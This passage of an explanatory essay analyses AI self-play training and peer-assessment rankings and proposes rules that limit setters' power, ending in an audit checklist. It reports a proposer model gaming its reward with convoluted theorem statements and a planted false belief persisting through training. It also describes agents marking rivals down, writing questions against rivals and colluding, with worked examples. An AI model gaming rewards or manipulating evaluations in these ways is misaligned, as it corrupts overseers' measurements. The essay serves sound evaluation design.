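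R-Zero raised one small model's average on mathematics benchmarks by 6.49 points in three rounds. But when Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the method for ten rounds in *Questioning the Questions*, the solver ended up 11.57 points worse than before training.

GPT-5.6 Sol checked 200 questions from each of the first five rounds. The share that were valid, with no missing conditions or contradictions, fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero trains the solver only on questions where its answers partly agree, and this filter lowered the valid share further, to 27.64% in the fifth round. Broken questions often divide the solver's answers, so they tend to pass the filter.

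Li and colleagues tested whether the invalid questions did harm by training the same starting model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. One version contained 507 invalid questions, which GPT-5.6 Sol had repaired in the other. The model averaged 46.54 after training on the first version and 49.91 after training on the second. Invalid questions therefore explain part of the decline, though this experiment did not reproduce the whole ten-round collapse.

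The questions also became repetitive. Three types made up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero penalises repetition by comparing wording, but differences in phrasing split the most common type into 22 groups, each of which drew only a small penalty. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that R-Zero compares questions only within the current batch, so the proposer can return to the same material in a later round.

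Li and colleagues' own method, R-Quest, first trains the solver to recognise invalid questions. It also compares each new question with eight others from the batch and gives the proposer no reward for difficulty if any of them is the same type. A question has about a 43% chance of passing if 10% of the batch shares its type, and about a 6% chance if 30% does. After ten rounds, the solver scored 5.75 points higher than at the start. The method still relies on an outside model, because GPT-5.6 Sol labelled the examples of invalid questions.

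Reliable marking does not prevent this kind of drift. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a model propose theorems for a solver to prove, and the program Lean checked the proofs. When the proposer's reward depended only on how often the solver succeeded, the proposer learned to write long, convoluted statements, over 80% of which ended in a choice between alternatives ("this or that holds"). These statements were hard enough to earn a reward but taught the solver little.

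Bailey and colleagues solved this by multiplying the reward by a score from a "guide", a copy of the original model that rates how clear and relevant each proposal is. The proposals then stayed close in style to the original problems. After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter solver had solved more of the target problems than a model almost a hundred times larger solved in four attempts at each. The researchers still had considerable influence over the guide, since they wrote its instructions after reading many proposals and noting their flaws.

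### When running the code gives the wrong answer

Running a program shows what it does, but not whether that is what the question asked for. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju tested this in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) by training a small model to misread "at most n" as "less than n". Asked how many numbers in the list 3, 5, 7, 7 are at most 7, it would answer two instead of four. The model then wrote questions in words, along with programs to produce the answer keys.

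In the first round, the programs gave the answer that follows from the misreading on all 431 questions of this type that Chauhan and colleagues could check. After three rounds of training on answer keys produced this way, the model answered correctly at most 3% of the time. When a copy without the misreading wrote the programs instead, the model answered correctly 23% to 58% of the time across four runs. This is a best case, because the researchers already knew of a model that did not share the mistake.

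Even a correct answer key may not be enough to fix a mistake that the model makes almost every time. Chauhan and colleagues had also taught the model to count from zero, so that it took "the second smallest" to mean the third. Training used only questions that the solver answered correctly in one to seven of eight attempts. The solver almost never correctly answered questions affected by the counting mistake, so the filter discarded nearly all of them as too hard. In one six-round run the mistake barely changed, though in another run the model began to overcome it after a slow start.

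The model was also poor at writing the questions it needed. After learning the correct meaning of "at most", it began to count numbers slightly above the limit when the limit itself was not in the list, a case its training questions had almost never covered. When the researchers asked the misreading model for questions of this kind, none of the 2,061 they could check fitted the request, compared with 27% of the unaltered model's questions.

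### What each setter stands to gain

A red-teamer, a training proposer and a rival in a contest benefit from asking different questions. Let *s* be the target's success rate on a question, and let *a* be the success rate of the model that set it. In red-teaming, an acceptable reply counts as a success. The table uses Absolute Zero's reward for the proposer and a simplified rule for the rival, since real contests vary.

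| Question | Red-teamer gains 1 − s | Proposer gains 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1 | Rival gains a − s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setter and target always succeed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Setter always succeeds, target half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Setter always succeeds, target never does | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neither ever succeeds | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Only the red-teamer gains from a test nobody could pass, such as one that treats every reply as harmful. It therefore has the strongest incentive to broaden the definition of failure, so it should not also act as the judge. A rival needs questions it can answer itself, which encourages it to choose ones that suit its own strengths. The proposer earns nothing by exposing a mistake the solver always makes, even though a safety tester would particularly want to know about it.

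These incentives apply only if training or scoring rewards the model that picks the tests. Perez and colleagues rewarded Gopher for finding failures, whereas the auditors in Petri and Bloom follow instructions. The people who run an audit can have incentives too. For example, a company that tests its own model may prefer to find fewer failures than a red-teamer would.

The proposer's incentive also makes its questions a poor benchmark for comparing models. The questions target one solver's weak points, so they would tend to make that solver look worse than other models, as questions filtered against a single model tend to do.

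## Rules that limit the setter's power

An organiser can influence a setter by changing what the setter gains from its questions, or can restrict what the setter may choose. Each restriction covers only some of the setter's choices, so most assessments need several.

### Before anyone writes a question

A topic quota fixes how many questions each setter writes on each topic. Suppose A beats B by 30 points on one topic and ties with it on five others. If A writes all its questions on its best topic, it leads by 30 points on that set. If it must write equally on all six topics, it leads by 5 points, which is its true lead across the six. If twelve agents write equal shares of the test, A's own set adds 2.5 points to its overall lead without the quota and 0.4 points with it.

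A quota on topics still lets the setter choose subjects within each topic, as the models did in MathDuels, and disguise one subject as many, as Fior did. The quota therefore has to be based on the methods that questions require, and someone other than the setter has to count them. Whoever draws up the list of topics also gains power, like the person who chooses the axes in Shepsle's committee. Prem and colleagues limited their own discretion by copying the distribution of specialties among American doctors. Organisers in other fields could use records of what people ask models to do.

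Another option is to draw the setter by lot, as AutoBench does for each task, so that no agent can secure the role for itself. If one of twelve agents is drawn to write the whole test, all have an equal chance of being chosen, but the one chosen gets all the advantage. Drawing a new setter for each question spreads the advantage, though not evenly. In a test of 300 questions, each agent would write 25 on average, but the number would typically vary from 16 to 34. Assigning each agent exactly 25 removes this variation and has no drawback. A lottery also doesn't limit what setters ask. If a fifth of an agent's questions target a rival, about a fifth of a random sample of them will too.

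Weights and rubrics are easiest to misuse after the agents have submitted their answers. In the earlier example with a coding specialist, a writing specialist and an all-rounder, anyone who sets the weights after seeing the scores can pick the winner. Fixing the criteria in advance removes this option.

Research on hiring provides evidence that it matters when criteria are set. *Constructed Criteria* (Uhlmann and Cohen, 2005) reports three studies in which people assessed men and women for jobs stereotypically associated with one gender. Participants decided that the job required whatever credentials the applicant of their preferred gender had, even though they did not see the male and female applicants as having different strengths. When participants committed to their criteria before learning the applicants' gender, the discrimination disappeared.

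This finding applies only partly to peer assessment. The participants were not applying for the job themselves, and they committed to criteria before receiving the information that would have biased them. An agent competing under its own rubric may already know its strengths, so it can commit early to criteria that suit it. Advance commitment should therefore work better when an outsider writes the rubric than when a contestant does.

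It also prevents the organiser from repairing a rubric that turns out to omit something important. If a rubric needs changing after the contest, the organiser can publish the ranking under both versions.

A setter can prove that the criteria have not changed by leaving them with a third party, as Fior and Tartaglia did. But rivals cannot object to criteria they have not seen, so someone has to read the criteria before they take effect.

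### Checking questions and letting rivals strike them

A validity check looks for wrong answer keys, missing conditions and ambiguous wording. It is worth doing because *Silencer* found that wrong keys were the largest source of self-bias. The checker should not be a contestant or a close relative of one, because it might change a key to match a mistake the contestant also makes. But if all the strongest models are competing, the checker will be weaker than they are and may reject questions it cannot follow. Programs can check some keys, and human experts can check others, though they cost more.

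Suppose 10 of 100 questions are broken, and the checker catches 8 of them but also rejects 5 sound ones. The share of broken questions falls from 10% to about 2%. Losing 5 sound questions matters little unless most of them came from one setter, so the organiser should publish the number of rejections for each setter. Some contests, such as The Token Games, also penalise setters for invalid questions. Setters can still write sound questions that favour themselves.

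Rivals have more reason than a checker to look for such questions. An organiser could let each agent strike a few, much as lawyers can reject some potential jurors. There appear to be no published tests of this rule in AI peer assessment, but an example shows what it could achieve. A writes six questions, and B may strike one:

| A's expected lead over B on each question | Average lead | After B strikes one |
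|---|---|---|
| 50, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 |

Striking works against one extreme question but not against a small advantage on every question. A setter that expects strikes will spread its advantage across the questions. Even if Tartaglia could have struck some of Fior's problems, the rest would still have required the same secret rule.

The right to strike questions can also hide weaknesses. If B handles dates badly and strikes the only question about dates, its score will be too high. To prevent this, the organiser can replace each struck question with another on the same topic from a different setter. B must also see the questions before striking any, so it should review and strike them in a separate session from the test. Even then, agents that are good at predicting their own failures will benefit more from the rule.

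### When one agent proposes and another chooses

If agent A proposes two tests and agent B picks one, A can still propose two tests that both favour A. When two people divide a cake by having one cut and the other choose, the cutter gets the piece that is left and so has a reason to make the pieces equal. A has no such reason, because both agents take the same test.

The procedure works better if A has to divide a fixed list of criteria. Suppose an organiser wants to use two of the four criteria below, and the agents can predict their scores:

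| Criterion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 90 | 50 | 80 |
| Mathematics | 80 | 60 | 58 |
| Translation | 60 | 70 | 58 |
| Writing | 50 | 80 | 72 |
| Average | 70 | 65 | 67 |

If A and B each try to do as well as possible against the other, the result depends on the procedure:

| How A and B choose two criteria | Criteria used | A's average lead over B |
|---|---|---|
| A picks them | Coding and mathematics | 30 |
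| A proposes two pairs, which may overlap, and B picks one | Coding and translation | 15 |
| A divides the list into two pairs, and B picks one | Either coding and writing, or mathematics and translation | 5 |
| B picks them | Translation and writing | −20 |

A leads B by 5 points on the full list. No matter how A divides the list into two pairs, its leads on them average 5, so B can always choose a pair on which A leads by 5 or less. The same is true of any list that A has to divide into equal halves, so A can't gain from the division. Whoever wrote the full list can still favour one side.

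B's choice does not protect C. C would come first on coding and writing, with 76 points, and last on mathematics and translation, with 58. B trails A by 5 points on either pair, so it would pick mathematics and translation to finish second instead of third. This would also move A from second place to first. If the organiser drew the chooser by lot after A had divided the list, A would have to consider both rivals, but the chooser could still harm the agent left out. Using only half of the criteria also makes the scores noisier.

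Romer and Rosenthal's budget model suggests giving B a fallback as another protection. If B could reject both of A's proposals and insist on the full list, A could never lead by more than 5, even if its two pairs overlapped. Where no agreed list exists, a standard test written by an outside author could serve as the fallback.

### The incentive that own-set exclusion creates

Own-set exclusion, the simplest rule at the scoring stage, still lets a setter affect its rivals' scores, as the table in the section on measurement shows. In that table, each agent gains 10 points on its own set, and its true ability is what it would score on a set of average difficulty written by another agent.

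| | Answerer A | Answerer B | Answerer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's questions | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| B's questions | 75 | 75 | 55 |
| C's questions | 65 | 55 | 55 |
| Average over all sets | 73.3 | 63.3 | 53.3 |
| Average without own set | 70 | 57.5 | 52.5 |
| True ability | 70 | 60 | 50 |

Own-set exclusion halves B's lead over C, from 10 points to 5, because C wrote the hardest set, B wrote the easiest, and neither is scored on its own. The plain average gives the correct gaps here because all three agents gain equally from their own questions, so exclusion makes this ranking less accurate. Exclusion would help if the agents' home advantages differed a lot and their sets were about equally hard.

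C could exploit the rule by writing harder questions. If its set were 10 points harder, B's average would fall to 52.5, level with C's. If the set were 35 points harder, A's average would fall to 52.5, and C, the weakest agent, would tie for first without improving its own answers. The incentive weakens in a larger group, where each set is a smaller share of the test. A validity check would not prevent this, because C's questions could be sound.

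*Manipulation and Peer Mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2022) describes a similar effect when agents grade one another. Suppose A gives itself 9 and B 8, while B gives A 6 and itself 5. Both think A is better. If the organiser ignores self-grades, A is left with 6 and B with 8, because only B benefits from A's generous marking. Ng and Sun (2003) showed that this conflict between excluding self-grades and respecting unanimous opinion arises generally, not only when grades are averaged.

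### Anchor questions and difficulty adjustment

An organiser can compare agents that sat different tests by adding anchor questions, which every agent answers and no contestant wrote. If the anchors were of average difficulty, agents A, B and C would score about 70, 60 and 50 on them. A and B each score 5 points lower on C's questions than on the anchors, so C's set is 5 points harder. C should therefore score 45 on its own questions but scores 55, a home advantage of 10 points.

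Anchors also make it possible to compare separate assessments. Margalit and colleagues note that their scores are relative to one group of models, and that comparing different runs requires shared questions or some other calibration. But whoever writes the anchors becomes a setter, and reused anchors may leak into training data. A small set of anchors also gives noisy scores.

An organiser can also adjust for difficulty without anchors by comparing each pair of agents on questions that neither wrote. In the table, this gives the correct gaps between the three agents. C would gain nothing by making its set 35 points harder for everyone, because the gaps would not change.

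Like the Rasch model, this adjustment treats a question as equally hard for everyone, so it does not remove the effect of a question aimed at one rival. Suppose C finds questions that lower B's score but not A's. With own-set exclusion alone, C catches up with B by lowering B's score on C's own set by 10 points. When the adjustment is added and fitted by least squares, C has to lower that score by 30 points.

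Such an attack can make the results inconsistent. After a 30-point drop, A beats B by 40 and B beats C by 10, so A should beat C by 50, but it leads by only 20. With three agents, the organiser can see the inconsistency but not which set caused it. A larger group provides more comparisons, and the organiser can search for questions that one agent fails although weaker agents answer them correctly. Some of these questions will expose a real weakness, so the organiser should review them before removing any.

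### Keeping an agent's ratings out of its own result

Agents that judge one another can improve their own rank by marking rivals down. Suppose A's answers average 8.0 and B's average 8.2. A can move ahead by giving B lower scores, even if the organiser ignores self-ratings. Margalit and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their ranking. They did not instruct their models to exploit it, but people in a similar position often exploit it. Olckers and Walsh cite research on employees who marked down coworkers competing for the same promotion, and on laboratory participants who sabotaged rivals in contests to produce art or label envelopes.

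A selection rule is impartial if an agent's reports about the others cannot affect whether that agent is selected. Holzman and Moulin (2013) point out in *Impartial Nominations for a Prize* that a vote for a rival changes the voter's relative standing, so counting votes is not impartial. In *Sum of Us*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) propose dividing the agents into groups at random and choosing winners from each group using only votes from outside it.

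An impartial rule may have to reject the only agent with a nomination. Suppose A and B nominate each other and nobody else votes. A rule that picks one winner without using chance must leave out at least one of them, say B. If B withdraws its vote, impartiality requires that B still loses, although B is now the only agent with a nomination. Alon and colleagues proved that the same problem arises for any number of winners smaller than the whole group. Requiring every agent to nominate exactly one other does not fully solve it. Holzman and Moulin proved that, even with this requirement, no impartial rule that picks one winner without using chance can guarantee both that the winner has at least one nomination and that an agent nominated by everyone else wins.

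Randomization helps impartial rules select agents with many nominations. When Alon and colleagues' rule divides agents randomly into two groups and selects one winner, the winner's expected number of nominations is at least a quarter of the most-nominated agent's. Fischer and Klimm's *Optimal Impartial Selection* raises this guarantee to a half and shows that no impartial rule can do better.

The loss can be much smaller when there are many winners. Aziz, Lev and colleagues (2016), in *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment*, simulated 130 applicants reviewing one another's proposals for 30 places. Under their rule, votes from outside each group also determine how many places it gets. The rule selected about one more applicant from outside the true top 30 than taking the highest scores did. The simulated reviewers were honest, so this measures the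 loss from the protection when nobody cheats. A contest among a dozen models for first place is closer to the single-winner case, where the guarantees are weak. Aziz and colleagues also found that running a single-winner rule repeatedly to fill several places destroys its impartiality.

A developer that enters several models could have them collude. Alon and colleagues showed that if even two agents can collude, no rule that prevents both from gaining by it can guarantee much more than a random draw. With twelve agents and one winner, the guarantee is at most an eleventh of the leader's nominations, compared with a twelfth for a random draw. If the organiser knows which models are related, it can put them all in the same group, where none of their votes affect their own or each other's chances.

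A good voting rule can reduce the effect of judges' bias without making the evaluation impartial. In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had six GPT-4o and Claude models rank one another's answers, then found the combined ranking that disagreed least with the judges' rankings. On one set of general reasoning questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked itself 0.9 places higher than its peers did, but including the models' self-rankings improved its final position by only 0.04 places and that of the newest GPT-4o model by 0.31. GPT-4 had written these questions, and no method of combining the rankings could show whether its choice of questions favoured the GPT-4o models. Gao and colleagues leave strategic voting to future work.

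### Why impartial selection does not cover the questions

The theorems concern what agents report about one another and treat each agent's quality as given. But a setter can change the evidence that honest judges base their reports on.

Suppose A and B are in one group, C and D in the other, and the organiser will select one agent from each. All four answer A's questions, one of which needs a trick B does not know. C and D honestly give B a low score, and A wins its group. A's question decided this result, but the selection is still impartial in the theorems' sense because A's ratings had no effect on it.

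The organiser can close this gap by separating the questions as well as the ratings. A and B answer only questions written by C and D, and C and D answer only questions written by A and B. A and B then take the same test, so nothing A asks or reports can affect whether it beats B, however hard its questions are. This extends the reasoning behind Alon and colleagues' rule, but there appears to be no published trial of it with AI agents.

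However, A and C take different tests, so the organiser cannot compare them directly. If C and D are the two best agents, one of them will lose its place to a weaker agent from the other group. Anchor questions could help the organiser decide how many places each group deserves. A setter that gains nothing from its questions also has no reason to write good ones, so validity checks become more important.

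Olckers and Walsh describe two alternatives to impartiality: rewarding truthful reports and auditing them. The US National Science Foundation tried rewards in a pilot that gave reviewers bonus points for their own proposals when their rankings agreed with the consensus. Aziz and colleagues object that this encouraged reviewers to guess what others would say. Audits are easier to apply to questions, since an auditor can write new questions on a setter's topics and check whether the setter still leads.

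### A checklist for a published peer ranking

1. Find out who chose the topics, questions, answer keys, rubric and weights. Treat a model from a contestant's family as a contestant.
2. Read the setters' instructions. Note whether they mention rivals, a ranking or a reward for questions that others fail.
3. Look for evidence that the organisers fixed the criteria and scoring formula before they saw any answers. If there is none, recalculate the ranking with other reasonable weights.
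4. Count the distinct questions by setter and topic, treating rewordings of the same problem as one.
5. Check who reviewed the answer keys and how many questions each setter lost. Be wary if the organisers used contestants' answers to decide which questions to keep.
6. See whether all the agents answered the same questions. If they sat out their own, look for a difficulty adjustment. If they answered their own, look for an estimate of home advantage.
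7. Remove one setter's questions at a time and recalculate everyone's score. If the leader changes when a particular set is missing, inspect that set before trusting the result. If the data needed for this are not public, treat close positions as undecided.
8. Check whether agents judged themselves, their relatives or their direct rivals, and whether an independent judge gives a similar order.
9. Compare the ranking with results on questions from outside the group, particularly on topics that few of the setters chose.
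10. Make sure that the margins of error come from resampling questions, or groups of duplicates, and not individual ratings.
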